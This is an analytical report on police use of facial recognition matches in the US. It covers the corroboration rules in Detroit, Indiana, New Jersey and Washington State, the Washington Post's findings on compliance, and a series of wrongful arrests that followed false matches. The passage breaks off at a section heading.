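The stronger objection applies even when the match is reliable, because the line-up tests the same resemblance again. Further support from a second face search or a colleague's opinion of the pictures would not solve this, since the witness would still be looking at someone chosen for his face. Fitzgerald therefore distinguishes suspicion based on appearance from suspicion based on other evidence, such as fingerprints at the scene, and considers witnesses less reliable when the suspect was put in the line-up because of his appearance. The Facial Identification Scientific Working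 Group, which sets standards for face examiners, says in draft guidance not to corroborate a match solely with an eyewitness.

Detroit and Indiana now require other evidence before a witness line-up that follows a face search, but American courts have not settled whether the Constitution requires it. In Woodruff's case, the U.S. District Court for the Eastern District of Michigan did not decide whether the search had tainted the line-up, because she had not adopted the ACLU's argument (*Order Granting Defendant's Motion for Summary Judgment*, 2025).

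Looking for independent evidence first also makes the line-up less important. In the earlier example, checking where each suspect was at the time of the crime raised the share of correct matches from 31% to 90%. A witness's pick with a ratio of 2.7 would then raise it to about 96%. The location check would also clear 95% of the innocent suspects before any witness could pick them.

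## What police rules require and how often they are followed

Police forces' rules on face matches differ mainly in how much they leave to the detective's judgment. Many forces have made arrests that broke even their own undemanding rules.

### Three strengths of rule

The weakest rules only describe what a match is. The ACLU's *Police Say a Simple Warning Will Prevent Face Recognition Wrongful Arrests* quotes guidance from the International Association of Chiefs of Police that calls a search result "a strong clue, and nothing more", which officers must then corroborate against "other facts and investigative findings". Forces from Los Angeles County to the Indiana State Police give similar warnings. This wording does not specify which facts count, how many an officer needs or who decides.

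A middle kind of rule bars officers from arresting someone on a match alone. For example, a California bill, AB 1814, barred officers from using a match as the sole basis for an arrest or search and barred judges from granting a warrant based only on a match, according to the California Senate Judiciary Committee. The state Assembly passed the bill 70 to 0, according to the California Senate Public Safety Committee's *AB 1814*.

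Police can satisfy a rule against arrests based solely on a match by adding any second piece of evidence, however weak. Detroit's 2019 policy barred such arrests, according to the local news site BridgeDetroit. Detroit police arrested Porcha Woodruff under that policy in 2023. A witness had picked her photograph from a line-up, so the match was no longer the only evidence.

In November 2026 a federal judge in Kentucky applied a similar standard under the Constitution. Alain Vizcay Osorio had sued a detective in Florence, alleging that the detective arrested him for cheque fraud based only on a face match. ID Tech's *Judge Lets Wrongful-Arrest Suit Over Face Recognition Match Proceed* (2026) reports that Judge S. Chad Meredith refused to dismiss the suit. He held that the Constitution forbids arrests based on "nothing more than an uncorroborated conclusion by AI". For now, he also denied the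 detective qualified immunity, which protects officials from damages unless they broke clearly established law.

The ruling makes it riskier for officers to skip corroboration, but it is preliminary. Judges generally assume at this stage that the claimant's allegations are true, and the detective denies wrongdoing. Like the word "sole", the quoted standard also does not settle how much corroboration is enough.

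The strongest rules specify what counts as corroboration and who must approve an arrest. Detroit adopted such rules in 2024.

### Detroit's rules, step by step

The settlement of Robert Williams's lawsuit bound Detroit to two directives, one on face searches and one on line-ups. The U.S. District Court for the Eastern District of Michigan can enforce the settlement until June 2028, and the city may not weaken the new protections before then.

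A detective may request a search only when investigating a homicide, robbery, sexual assault, aggravated assault or first-degree home invasion (a break-in by an armed intruder or while somebody is at home). The theft of five watches from a shop would not qualify. The detective must also confirm that they have completed face recognition training. An examiner then describes the quality of the probe image on a form and must reject the request if the image is unsuitable. The directive sets no minimum resolution, so the examiner still judges suitability by eye, which the experiments with shrunken photographs suggest is unreliable.

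The examiner searches a police database that includes arrest photographs. A supervisor must approve any request for the state police to search their larger database. The first search covers fewer photographs than the one that produced Williams's name, which should reduce the number of close look-alikes.

If the examiner finds a likely match, a second examiner and a supervisor must also sign the lead. The directive's term for this is corroboration, but all three people are judging the same resemblance. The directive has no rule against the second examiner knowing whom the first one chose.

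The detective must attach the lead report to any warrant request that names the person. The report includes the original picture and any edited version, and lists problems such as poor light or low resolution. It also gives the dates of the matching photograph and any other photographs of that person in the database. A prosecutor reading such a report about Williams could have asked why the software had picked his expired licence over his newer one. The report form records how many candidates the search returned but has no space for the person's rank or similarity score.

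Every report includes a warning that the result "will always be false when the suspect does not have a photo" in the database. This warning is more useful than the old one because it gives the reader a specific reason to doubt the match.

The line-up rules address most of the faults in the Williams case:

- A supervisor must first make sure that reliable, independent evidence links the suspect to the crime. A face match does not count.
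- The witness must have seen the culprit in person, and must describe the incident again before the line-up to show that they remember it.
- An officer who does not know which person is the suspect shows the photographs one at a time. None of them may come from a face search.
- Nobody may tell the witness that police used face recognition.
- Police must record the procedure on video if possible, and the witness must state how confident they are.

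To make an arrest, detectives need "additional independent reliable evidence" as well as the match and a positive identification in such a line-up. The lead report has boxes for DNA and fingerprint database matches, telephone and social media records, and witness statements.

The directive does not define "independent", and its examples are somewhat ambiguous. It lists "eyewitness testimony" as one way to establish probable cause. A detective could use that category for a neighbour who recognised the culprit during the robbery or for a second witness who thought the suspect looked like the robber, but only the neighbour would be independent of the search.

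Before an arrest or warrant request, the detective needs written approval from two commanders, the detective's own and the head of Investigative Operations, who each mark the form "approved" or "denied". In all, five people other than the detective must sign before a prosecutor sees the case. The directive does not require either commander to compare the faces or watch the video. They may notice that the box for an alibi check is empty, but they are less likely to notice that the detective has misdescribed evidence.

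Officers can be fired for misusing face recognition. Each week, the department must tell the city's Board of Police Commissioners, which oversees the police, how many searches it ran, for which crimes, and how many produced leads.

### Indiana, New Jersey and Washington State

In Indiana, police who have used face recognition to identify a suspect may not hold a line-up without "other evidence" to support a belief that the suspect committed the crime, under the Indiana Code's *Use of facial recognition technology* (2025). The law took effect on 1 July 2025, according to the Indiana Office of Court Services' *Eyewitness identification procedures* (2025).

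The Indiana rule puts the steps in the right order but is much looser than Detroit's. It does not require the other evidence to be independent, so a detective might argue that a colleague's opinion of the two pictures is enough. It also does not require anyone to approve the line-up. Because it covers only line-ups, a detective who seeks a warrant without holding a line-up has to meet only the ordinary standard of probable cause.

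Some officers may not know about the rule on face matches. The State of Indiana's *2025 Legal Update* (2025), which summarises the year's new laws for police, leaves it out but covers the same act's other requirements, such as using at least five fillers and warning witnesses that the culprit may be absent. The Innocence Project's *Indiana Passes First Eyewitness Identification Reform Bill* does feature the rule prominently, and officers may learn about it in other ways.

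A New Jersey legislative committee has advanced a bill to limit the use of face matches in arrest warrants, ID Tech reported in November 2026. If the bill became law, a judge could enforce the limit before the arrest, provided the warrant application disclosed the match. A separate bill, A-759, would only require the state's attorney general to study how police use facial recognition and recommend a statewide policy, according to *NJ lawmakers want safeguards for police use of AI, facial recognition software* (Janoski, 2026).

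Washington State requires human review instead of a particular kind of evidence. Under the Revised Code of Washington's *Meaningful human review* (2020), agencies that use face recognition to make decisions with legal or similarly significant effects must ensure "meaningful human review". These include decisions about criminal justice, housing, jobs, health care and other necessities. The Revised Code of Washington (2021) defines such review as "review or oversight" by one or more trained people with authority to alter the decision.

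A reviewer needs the authority to stop an arrest to protect someone who was wrongly flagged. But the definition does not require the reviewer to be independent of the person who made the decision, to see the original pictures or to work without knowing the first conclusion. It also does not require review before the agency acts. Quartz's *Microsoft is shaping facial recognition bills across the US* similarly criticizes letting an agency use the software to deny people basic services as long as a trained person has the power to overturn the result. An agency could satisfy such a rule with a reviewer who approves every result.

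Police might also argue that the review requirement does not apply to a lead, since a detective, not the software, decides whom to arrest. But the contents of the Revised Code of Washington's *Facial Recognition* (2020) also list separate sections on training, disclosure to defendants and limits on police use, so the chapter does not rely on review alone.

| Rule | Can a match plus a line-up satisfy it? | Must further evidence be independent? | Who must approve? |
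|---|---|---|---|
| Warning that a match is only a lead | Usually | Rarely stated | Nobody named |
| Match cannot be the sole basis (California bill) | Yes | No | A judge, for warrants |
| Indiana's line-up rule | Only with other evidence before the line-up | No | Nobody named |
| Washington State's review requirement | Yes, if the reviewer agrees | No | One trained person who can alter the decision |
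| Detroit's 2024 directives | No | Yes | Three people for the lead, two commanders for the arrest |

### Evidence from police records

The broadest evidence on compliance comes from The Washington Post's *Arrested by AI* (2025). Reporters identified 75 police departments that used face recognition, and 40 of them shared records of cases where it had led to arrests. Records from 17 departments were not detailed enough to show whether officers had tried to corroborate the matches. Of the other 23 departments, 15 had arrested people without any independent evidence linking them to the crime. Most of these arrests went against their departments' own policies.

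The result counts departments rather than arrests, so a department that neglected corroboration once counts the same as one that never sought it. If each of the 23 departments had made 20 arrests after face matches, and the 15 had each made one without independent evidence, the overall rate of such arrests would be about 3%. If the 15 had made all their arrests that way, it would be 65%. The study therefore doesn't show how often officers apply the safeguard, which is the figure needed for the earlier model. It does show that breaches are not confined to a few badly run forces.

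The 23 departments may also be unrepresentative. If all 17 departments with poor records had always corroborated their matches, the share of departments with at least one breach would be 15 of 40, or 38%. If each of the 17 had failed to do so at least once, the share would be 80%. Another 35 departments shared no records of such arrests.

An arrest without independent evidence is not necessarily an arrest of the wrong person. The Post found four such cases in Florence, the Kentucky city where police arrested Osorio. One suspect had pleaded guilty to theft and the other three cases were still pending. (The report does not make clear whether Osorio's was one of them.)

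Some of the breaches may reflect disagreement over what corroboration means. According to a summary of the project by The Washington Post, police often "confirmed" a match only by comparing the faces by eye or holding a line-up. The Post did not treat either as an independent check, and the experiments on reviewers and line-ups support that judgement. But a detective whose policy calls only for "further investigation" could sincerely believe that a line-up is enough. Some departments told reporters that officers can judge for themselves whether two photographs show the same person.

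In *Garbage In, Garbage Out* (2019), Clare Garvie found that officers in most places seemed to receive no clear guidance on what additional evidence they needed. Detroit has since made the wording of its warning slightly stricter. In 2019 it called for "further investigation", and it now calls for "further independent investigation".

Vague rules do not explain every breach. Some officers either had not understood the usual warning that a match is not an identification or felt free to ignore it. Police called an uncorroborated result a "100% match" in one report that The Washington Post obtained. In Indiana, a detective obtained a warrant after writing that the software had been used to "positively identify" the suspect, the ACLU reports. Police in Jacksonville, Florida, treated search candidates as probable cause, according to *With wrongful arrests, Jacksonville police show how not to use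 facial recognition* (McConvey, 2026).

Poor training may be part of the reason. *Facial Recognition Services* (2023), a US Government Accountability Office audit of seven federal law enforcement agencies, found that all seven had started using outside search services without requiring staff to take training in face recognition. They ran about 60,000 searches under those conditions. At the FBI, only 10 of the 196 staff who had used one service had completed the training. The audit covered federal agencies, not local police forces, but it shows that recommending training can achieve little. Detroit's requirement that examiners turn away any detective who has not confirmed being trained is harder to overlook.

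Officers who break the rules are also unlikely to be caught. Few departments keep records of their face searches, and when The Washington Post published its findings, only seven states had laws explicitly requiring police or prosecutors to disclose the searches. A defence lawyer who does not know that a case began with a face search has no reason to question the match.

New Jersey's Supreme Court ruled unanimously in June 2026 that the state must disclose any use of face recognition in criminal cases (EPIC, *New Jersey Court Rules State Must Disclose Facial Recognition Use*, 2026). The court rejected a lower court's requirement to disclose a fixed list of 13 kinds of information. Judges will instead decide case by case how much defendants should receive beyond the basic facts, according to The Jersey Vindicator. Disclosure comes too late to prevent the arrest in that case, but it gives detectives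 reason to expect questions about later arrests.

Prosecutors could provide an earlier check by refusing to charge anyone without independent evidence. Louis Kelly, the prosecutor for Florence, told The Washington Post that officers must be free "to use common sense and available methods". His approach leaves the decision to the officers whose judgement the check is supposed to test, although experienced officers may often be right.

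### The fall in Detroit's searches

Detroit is the best place to see what happens when a police force adopts strict rules. The clearest change so far is that its police have almost stopped using face recognition. The figures come from BridgeDetroit and from Biometric Update's *Tighter policies lead to fewer facial recognition searches for Detroit police*. Neither gives a total for 2022.

| Year | Searches | Searches that produced a possible match or lead |
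|---|---|---|
| 2020 | 115 | 60% |
| 2021 | 136 | Not given |
| 2023 | 100 | Not given |
| 2024 | 28 | Not given |
| 2025 | 9 | 1 search |

The police department and Ramis Wadood, an ACLU lawyer who represented Williams, both attribute the decline to the new rules. Wadood told BridgeDetroit that the policies were "having the intended impact". This is plausible, because a detective who must find independent evidence anyway, and then persuade two commanders, has less to gain from a search.

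The timing suggests that the rules explain only part of the drop in searches. The department says it introduced the changes in August 2024. Even if it ran all 28 of that year's searches in the seven months before then, the annual rate would have been 48, less than half the total for 2023, so the use of face recognition had already fallen sharply. Detectives may have become wary of the technology after Woodruff's arrest became public in 2023 and brought a lawsuit and criticism.

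But the department may have tightened its practice before the official start date. The lead report form attached to the settlement has a revision date of December 2023, and the police board approved the directives in May 2024. This makes it hard to separate the effects of publicity, lawsuits and new rules, especially because the lawsuits led to the rules.

Spending does not seem to explain the fall, because the department still ran 100 searches in 2023 despite having spent nothing on face recognition since 2022.

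Detectives could also have moved their searches to the Michigan State Police, which runs searches for other forces. BridgeDetroit asked the state police how often Detroit had requested this. An officer told the reporters to file a records request, for which they were quoted $1,000. They narrowed the request and were still waiting when the article appeared. Detroit police say their published figures already include searches by the state police. There is no evidence of hidden searches, but outsiders cannot yet check whether the published figures are complete.

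The share of searches that produced a lead fell too, from 60% in 2020 to one in nine in 2025. Nine searches is a small sample, but if each still had a 60% chance of producing a lead, the probability of getting at most one would be only about 0.4%. Perhaps the second examiner and the supervisor now reject weak matches. Detectives may also be using the technology only for difficult cases with poor pictures, or the smaller gallery may contain fewer culprits. The two figures may also measure different things, since the first counts possible matches and the second counts leads that three people approved.

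### The missing arrest figures

Fewer searches should mean fewer innocent people flagged, regardless of any later checks. If the risk per search stayed the same, cutting searches from 100 a year to nine would prevent 91% of the wrongful arrests that result from them. That reduction would come from using the technology less, so it would not be evidence that corroboration and review work when police do use it.

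The lack of publicly known wrongful arrests from Detroit's searches in 2024 and 2025 does not show that the new rules made searches safer. Three wrongful arrests in the city are publicly known, resulting from two misidentifications in 2019 and one in 2023. Detroit ran 351 searches in 2020, 2021 and 2023 alone, so the rate was at most about one known wrongful arrest per 117 searches. At that rate, there would be at least a 73% chance of no such arrest in the 37 searches run in 2024 and 2025, even if the new rules had not made searches any safer.

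Figures on arrests would be more informative. Ten arrests from ten leads in a year would suggest that the commanders were approving everything. If they had turned some down for lack of evidence, that would be direct evidence that the review was working. But the department told BridgeDetroit that it has no data on how many arrests or convictions have followed a face search, and its weekly reports to the police board need not include those figures. The lead report forms should already contain the commanders' decisions, so the department could count them without collecting anything new.

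The settlement also required the department to audit its past cases within 180 days. Auditors had to use a log of search requests beginning in February 2017 to find every lead followed by an arrest or an arrest warrant up to August 2023. For each lead, the auditors had to record whether police had held a line-up and what independent evidence they had. If a case rested only on a match, or only on a match and a line-up, the department had to notify the prosecutor.

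The department's audit provides a count of arrests with and without independent evidence, which the Post's study lacks. A police spokesperson confirmed to BridgeDetroit in 2026 that the audit was complete but could not immediately provide a summary of the findings. The results do not seem to be public. If the department released them, they would show how often detectives sought independent evidence under the old policies. Finding out whether the new rules have helped would require a similar audit of cases since 2024.

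### Stricter rules or a ban

Biometric Update, like other supporters of police face recognition, argues that it is useful when officers follow the rules, but acknowledges that police in Detroit and elsewhere have not always done so. The investigation of the attack on the US Capitol on 6 January 2021 is an example of careful use. Federal investigators gathered phone location data and social media posts as well as using face recognition, and The Washington Post reports more than 1,200 convictions. But they had far more resources than a detective investigating a robbery, and the culprits had often published the evidence themselves.

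The Michigan State Police argue on their website that a ban would force examiners to analyse images by hand, making investigations slower and more expensive. Detroit reported possible matches from 69 of its 115 searches in 2020 (60 percent), compared with a single lead in 2025. Some of the 69 were probably wrong, but if even a third were right, the city has given up around 20 correct leads a year. Nobody has published figures on how many of those crimes police would have solved without the software.

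The ACLU argues that warnings have failed to prevent wrongful arrests, citing police who had given or accepted such warnings and still arrested the wrong people. In Louisiana, for example, the police agency had promised in its contract with the software company to do further research, but officers obtained a warrant based on the match alone. The ACLU does not claim to know why warnings fail, but suggests trust in computers, poor training, pressure to close cases, racism and a lack of consequences as possible reasons. It concludes that the best answer is a ban, which more than 20 local jurisdictions had already adopted.

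Known wrongful arrests are a biased sample because they show only failures. The Post's study avoided this bias by starting with departments' records instead of known mistakes, and it also found that police widely neglected corroboration. Together, the arrests and the study are strong evidence that a warning without enforcement is inadequate.

They are weaker evidence against rules like Detroit's, which the ACLU's article predates. Wadood has since called Detroit's policies "best-in-the-nation", though he still thinks the number of searches "should be zero" because the technology is unreliable, especially for people with darker skin. He therefore objects partly to the software itself, and would still object if every officer followed the rules.

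Other forces probably could not copy Detroit's results. A federal court can enforce Detroit's rules, a civilian board receives weekly figures, and the ACLU can go back to court. A force that copied only the text of the directive would require the same signatures but face little outside pressure to make sure they reflected real checks. Detroit will lose part of that pressure when the court's jurisdiction ends in 2028.

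A ban is simpler to apply than a rule about evidence because nobody has to judge whether a fact is independent, but it still needs enforcement. The Washington Post reported that police in Austin and San Francisco repeatedly got round local bans by asking neighbouring forces to run searches for them. The officials who were supposed to prevent these searches did not see them, even though the results could still lead to arrests.

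## Wrongful arrests and what the checks did

In most of the publicly known wrongful arrests that followed a face match, someone checked the match before police acted on it. Lawsuits and news reports describe many of these checks in enough detail to show why they failed.

### Seventeen known cases

In April 2026 Yu and Wessler, of the ACLU, listed 14 people whom US police had wrongly arrested because of a false face match. Three others not on that list bring the total to at least 17: Alain Vizcay Osorio, who is suing the Kentucky detective who arrested him; Jalil Richardson, a North Carolina man whom police in Jacksonville, Florida, accused of selling a stolen car; and a Jacksonville father whom reporters call Nick. The true number is probably higher. Lawyers for another man, Robert Dillon, put it at more than two dozen since 2019 (Minor, 2026, *Fort Myers man sues Jax Beach police, JSO after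 AI facial recognition*).

| Person and year of arrest | Who ran the search | Further check | Fact that pointed to a mistake | Time held and outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Robert Williams, 2020 | Michigan State Police | Line-up, with a witness who had seen only the footage | He was driving home from work, his lawyers say | About 30 hours; prosecutors dropped the charges |
| Kimberlee Williams, 2021 | Unknown member of an online network | Detectives compared photographs | She lived in Oklahoma and had never been to Maryland | Six months; three counties dropped their charges in turn |
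| Randal Quran Reid, 2022 | Jefferson Parish sheriff's office, Louisiana | An officer compared photographs | He lived in Georgia | Nearly a week; the sheriff's office later paid $200,000 |
| Porcha Woodruff, 2023 | Detroit police | Line-up | She was eight months pregnant | Time not given; prosecutors dropped the charges |
| Robert Dillon, 2024 | Jacksonville Sheriff's Office | Line-up | He lived more than 300 miles away | Time not given; prosecutors dropped the charges |
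| Alain Vizcay Osorio, 2024 | Not given | None, according to his lawsuit | He was not at the bank | Time not given; prosecutors dropped the charges |
| Angela Lipps, 2025 | Not given | A detective compared photographs | She had never been to North Dakota | Five to six months; the charges ended in dismissal |
| Jalil Richardson, after a crime in 2025 | Jacksonville Sheriff's Office | Line-up | Timesheets put him at work in North Carolina | Nearly three months; prosecutors dropped the charges |

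Yu and Wessler's list also includes Christopher Gatlin in St. Louis, Javier Lorenzano-Nunez in Phoenix, Beau Burgess in Orlando and five people whose cases appear below.

These cases are only the known failures, so they cannot establish an error rate or show which check works best. Nobody knows how many face searches US police ran over the same years, or how many false matches a witness, detective, supervisor or judge caught in time.

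Nearly everyone in the table could prove that they had been somewhere else, which is partly why their cases are known. An innocent person who lived near the crime and spent that evening alone might be unable to show that the match was wrong, and might even plead guilty. A simple check of someone's whereabouts would therefore probably prevent a smaller share of wrongful arrests than the known cases suggest.

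### Comparing the photographs again

In July 2025 US Marshals arrested Angela Lipps, 50, at gunpoint in Tennessee while she was babysitting four young children, according to TechSpot's *Grandmother jailed for six months after facial recognition mistake* (2026). Police in Fargo, North Dakota, wanted her for bank fraud. A face search had returned her name, and a Fargo detective had decided that her photograph looked like the person in the security footage, according to an ACLU letter about a similar case (2026). Lipps told police she had never visited North Dakota.

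Fargo police said they had taken "additional investigative steps independent of AI" before seeking charges. The Daily Record's *‘That wasn’t me’*, a Washington Post report, quotes the statement but does not say what the steps were. If the main one was the detective's comparison, the statement is true in a narrow sense, because a person can compare two photographs without software. But the software had picked Lipps because she resembled the woman in the footage, so the detective was bound to see a resemblance too, and the comparison would not be independent evidence. Fargo police may have done more, and Lipps's lawsuit, which seeks $10 million from the city and the detective, could establish what they did.

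The ACLU describes similar comparisons by officers in three other cases. One led to Reid's arrest and another to Nijeer Parks's arrest in New Jersey in 2019. The third began in September 2023 at a casino in Reno, Nevada, whose face recognition system flagged Jason Killinger as a man the casino had banned. Killinger showed the police valid identification, but they believed the system, according to The Civil Rights Lawyer's blog post *Wrong Woman Jailed 13 Days For Triple Fatal Crash*.

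In 2022, transit police in Maryland asked Alonzo Sawyer's probation officer to confirm a face search result naming Sawyer, and the officer did. This should have been a stronger check than asking a stranger to compare faces, because people are usually much better at recognising someone they know, but the police had asked the officer to confirm a particular name. The officer later withdrew the identification, too late to prevent Sawyer's arrest and prosecution. Police could have shown the officer the picture without naming a suspect and asked whether the officer recognised anyone in it.

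### Line-ups after a match

Line-ups contributed to at least seven of the 14 arrests on Yu and Wessler's list, and Richardson's makes at least eight of 17.

Detroit police arrested Porcha Woodruff in February 2023 over a carjacking, after a face search produced her name and a witness picked her photograph. Six months later, the city's police chief acknowledged that it was "possible to taint the photo lineup" by including the person who looks most like the suspect. The officers who arrested Woodruff could see that she was heavily pregnant, but they went ahead. In the Robert Williams case, investigators saw the mistake only the day after his arrest, when he held the picture up beside his face. Giving arresting officers the original footage and the authority to call off the arrest would add a last check that takes little effort, though it would catch only obvious differences, such as Woodruff's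 pregnancy.

Police in Jacksonville Beach, Florida, had more reason to suspect Robert Dillon. They were looking for a man who had tried to lure a child at a fast-food restaurant in November 2023. An employee of the Jacksonville Sheriff's Office ran grainy security images through a face search system, which suggested Dillon. According to ACLU of Florida's *Florida Man Sues Police Over Wrongful Arrest Due to False Facial Recognition*, the warrant was based on that match and on one restaurant worker picking Dillon from a line-up. Biometric Update's *Florida man’s facial recognition match not probable cause for wrongful arrest* reports that police say two witnesses picked him, so the match was not the only reason for the arrest.

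Even two witnesses who chose the suspect would have left substantial doubt. If each choice had the likelihood ratio of 2.7 from the line-up experiment with the largest gallery, and the witnesses' errors were independent, the two choices together would raise the share of correct matches in the earlier example from 31% to 77%. Almost one suspect in four would still be innocent. Someone who closely resembles the culprit can fool both witnesses, so the true share of correct matches would probably be lower.

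The witness against Jalil Richardson seemed reliable because he had dealt with the culprit in person, as Detroit's rules now require of a line-up witness. In April 2025 he paid $30,000 for a car in a Jacksonville supermarket car park, from a seller who showed him a fake Georgia identity card. He found out that the car was stolen when he tried to register it. Police ran a face search, which Action News Jax's *Charlotte father of 10 says Jacksonville police AI misidentification cost him his* reports as an "85% match". A similarity score does not measure the chance that police had the right man, though a reader could easily take it that way.

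The buyer picked Richardson from a line-up. In the San Antonio Observer's *Florida Police Used AI to Jail A Black Man*, Richardson says the other men in it looked nothing like him. If so, the line-up was unfair as well as tainted by the search. Atlanta Black Star reports that he spent a month in a North Carolina jail and another 50 days in Jacksonville before prosecutors dropped the charges. His lawyer had produced timesheets showing that he was at work in North Carolina during the sale. Richardson says nobody had contacted him to find out whether he was in Florida.

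The sheriff's office objected to the phrase "police AI misidentification" and called face recognition "just one tool in a large toolbox", according to Common Dreams. Sheriff T.K. Waters had told reporters who asked about Dillon's arrest that if an officer offered him a match as probable cause, "I would probably kick you out of my office". The leadership in Jacksonville evidently knew the rule. In both cases officers had something besides the match, so they could have believed they were following it.

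### A lead that lost its source

The arrest of Kimberlee Williams shows how a face match can look like stronger evidence as it passes from person to person.

In December 2019 a woman used forged cheques to withdraw about $17,000 from a SunTrust bank branch in Montgomery County, Maryland. A bank investigator posted security pictures of her on CrimeDex, an online network where police and corporate investigators share information about suspects. Somebody replied with the name of Kimberlee Williams, a grandmother in Oklahoma with convictions for writing bad cheques. It is still unclear who replied, or what software and photographs they used.

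On 3 March 2020 the bank investigator told Montgomery County police that a reply to his post had "suggested, using facial recognition software" that the woman was Williams. He said he had then compared her arrest photographs with the bank's pictures. Ten days later he wrote to police in two other Maryland counties, Anne Arundel and Prince George's, about withdrawals there. He did not mention the software, and said only that the impostor "was recognized as" Williams, a suspect in the earlier case. The Montgomery case now appeared to support the other two, although all three depended on the same match.

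An Anne Arundel detective copied the investigator's wording into a police report. She noted Williams's record and wrote that a side-by-side comparison suggested Williams was the woman in the pictures. The record was weaker evidence than it seemed. The investigator's account suggests that the search covered arrest photographs, and if it did, everyone it could have returned had been arrested at some time. A history of cheque fraud is stronger evidence than just any record, but it does not show that someone was in Maryland.

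One officer, a Montgomery detective, did notice the gap. In an email on 20 April, copied to the Anne Arundel detective, he said he was unsure how the bank had identified Williams and planned "a separate verification". According to the dates in the ACLU's letter, the Anne Arundel detective had applied for charges on 8 April, so the email came too late to affect her application. It could still have led her to withdraw the charges, because police did not arrest Williams for another 14 months. The ACLU calls the email a warning that she failed to heed. Montgomery eventually charged Williams too, and the Post found no sign in the charging documents or incident reports that any of the three departments had checked where she was at the time.

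On 23 June 2021 Williams went with her daughter to deliver a food order to an army base in Oklahoma, where guards checked her identification and found the warrants. She spent 23 days in a local jail before an officer took her to Maryland. There, a Montgomery officer told her, "It's very obvious it's you." Gary Wells, the eyewitness researcher, looked at the same pictures for the Post and thought they clearly showed two different women. He presumably knew that the case had collapsed, so his comparison was not blind either, but he pointed to specific differences in the nose, eyes and moles.

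Montgomery dropped its charges on 14 October, but Williams then went to jail in Prince George's County and stayed there until the other two counties dropped theirs, on 13 and 17 December. A single email had spread the mistake to those two counties.

The ACLU wants Anne Arundel police to stop relying on face searches by outsiders. The objection is reasonable, because an outside searcher may follow no rules and may disclose nothing about the search. But such a ban would not have stopped the Anne Arundel detective, who had no idea that a face search was involved. She would also have needed a duty to ask how the bank knew the woman's name. The ACLU's letter lists other things that she could have asked:

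- who ran the search, and with which picture;
- how many other people it suggested;
- who compared the faces afterwards, and how.

If the bank could not answer, the detective would have had good reason to treat the name as an anonymous tip.

### Evidence that pointed the other way

In several cases police already had evidence against the match, or were about to get it. Detroit police arrested Michael Oliver in 2019 although he had tattoos covering both arms and the man in the picture did not. New York police arrested Trevis Williams in April 2025 although he was eight inches taller and 70 pounds heavier than the suspect. In the Parks case, police had sent DNA and fingerprints for analysis but did not wait for the results, which would have pointed to someone else.

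Each of these facts should have counted for more than the resemblance. A camera angle or a witness's poor memory might explain a height difference of an inch or two, but they are unlikely to explain eight. Yu and Wessler think face matches mislead police into believing they have found the culprit. Once detectives believe this, they explain away any differences, as the examiners who matched Brandon Mayfield's fingerprint did.

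Michael King, the expert witness in the Robert Williams case, told the Post that officers should "actively look for evidence that the person identified is not the right suspect". A department could require detectives to list on a form every visible difference between the suspect and the culprit, and to say where the suspect was at the time of the crime. A supervisor could then check the form. Detectives could still fill it in carelessly, but a supervisor who read "suspect has full-sleeve tattoos, culprit has none" would need a reason to sign it.

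Police seem to have had time for such checks. Robert Williams was arrested 15 months after the watch theft, Kimberlee Williams about 17 months after the last of the Maryland withdrawals, and Dillon nine months after the incident at the restaurant. A review lasting a day, or even a week, would have delayed these investigations only slightly.

### The Jacksonville father

In September 2026 reporters revealed another wrongful arrest by the Jacksonville Sheriff's Office, in a sting operation against people who solicit children for sex. Officers arrested "Nick", a 38-year-old father of two young children, for soliciting a child online and unlawful use of a two-way communication device, neither of which he had done. Webster-Bass (2026), in *She fumbled child-sex sting, but isn’t on list of unreliable cops*, found that the lead officer had relied on face recognition instead of investigating fully.

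*How AI-powered bungling by Florida cops cost a father his freedom* (Payne, 2026) reports that the case cost him $45,000 and that a court separated him from his daughter. A judge later ordered officials to expunge the case from the records, but at least one police report survived. An apology or a dismissal months later can undo only part of the damage from a charge like this, which makes the argument for a review before the arrest particularly strong.

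The aftermath also shows that discipline is a limited safeguard. American prosecutors keep "Brady lists" of officers whose credibility is in doubt, so they can warn defence lawyers before those officers testify. The prosecutors in Jacksonville left the lead officer off theirs. Their spokesman said officers generally go on the list for dishonesty or being arrested, "not for mistakes". Webster-Bass agrees that the officer was not dishonest.

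That policy makes sense for a list about honesty, since an officer who trusted a computer too much may still be a truthful witness. But it means the list does little to discourage careless arrests. In most of the known cases, the officers seem to have sincerely believed they had the right person, so a penalty only for lying would not have changed what they did.

### The judge who signs the warrant

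A judge or magistrate who decides whether to approve an arrest warrant reviews the case before police act on it. In Maryland, a district court commissioner makes this decision. When the Post asked about Kimberlee Williams, Anne Arundel police declined to discuss her case but said that they corroborate outside tips and that "an independent judicial officer" reviews all charges for probable cause.

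The commissioner is independent of the police but sees only the information they supply. According to the application, the impostor "was recognized as" Williams, which a reader would naturally take to mean that someone who knew her had seen the pictures. The application also mentioned earlier arrests "in several different jurisdictions" but named only the one in Oklahoma. According to the ACLU, none of the records connected her to Maryland or a neighbouring state. A commissioner who knew that an unidentified person had found her with a face search, and that she apparently lived more than a thousand miles away, would have had obvious reasons to ask for more information.

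In the earlier model's terms, this review happens every time ($a = 1$), but its chance of catching an error ($d$) depends on the person whose work it is meant to check. The police and the commissioner may also each rely on the other to do the checking.

Officers in the three counties left out the face search for different reasons. Montgomery police knew about it but did not mention it. Mitha Nandagopalan, a lawyer at the Innocence Project, told the Post that officers who do this are "hiding or burying the unreliable step". The other two departments did not know about the search because the bank had never told them. A duty to disclose face searches would have helped in one of the three counties.

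In Osorio's case, according to ID Tech, Judge S. Chad Meredith found "good reason" to believe that nobody would have issued the warrant if the detective had fully explained how he identified Osorio. Meredith was judging what another reviewer would have done, and he already knew that Osorio was innocent. Still, his finding is some evidence that a better-informed review would stop some arrests.

The request for Robert Williams's arrest mentioned the face match, and a prosecutor and a magistrate still approved it, so disclosure alone is not enough. When an application relies on a face match, a judge could refuse it unless it says what police did to try to rule the person out. The judge has no practical way to check an alibi personally, but could read an extra paragraph about the police's checks in a minute or two.

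### What defendants learn about the search

Williams did not find out for years that a face search had led to her arrest. The Post's reporting suggests that this is common, since police often use the technology without telling the accused or their lawyers.

The strongest evidence against Williams was her resemblance to the woman in the pictures. The defence had to persuade three sets of prosecutors that she just happened to look like her, which sounds like an unlikely coincidence. Disclosure would have let Williams's lawyer explain that the software had picked her out because of that resemblance, and ask who else was on the candidate list.

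It is hard to say how much sooner she would have been released. Her lawyer had alibi witnesses ready by early October 2021, when the defence asked a court to let one testify remotely, but she remained in jail for another ten weeks. Richardson and Osorio were also cleared of the charges by proving where they had been, not by discrediting the match. For someone already in custody, a prompt check of the alibi may be more useful than details of the software, although a defendant should not have to choose between them.

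### Two lawsuits with different results

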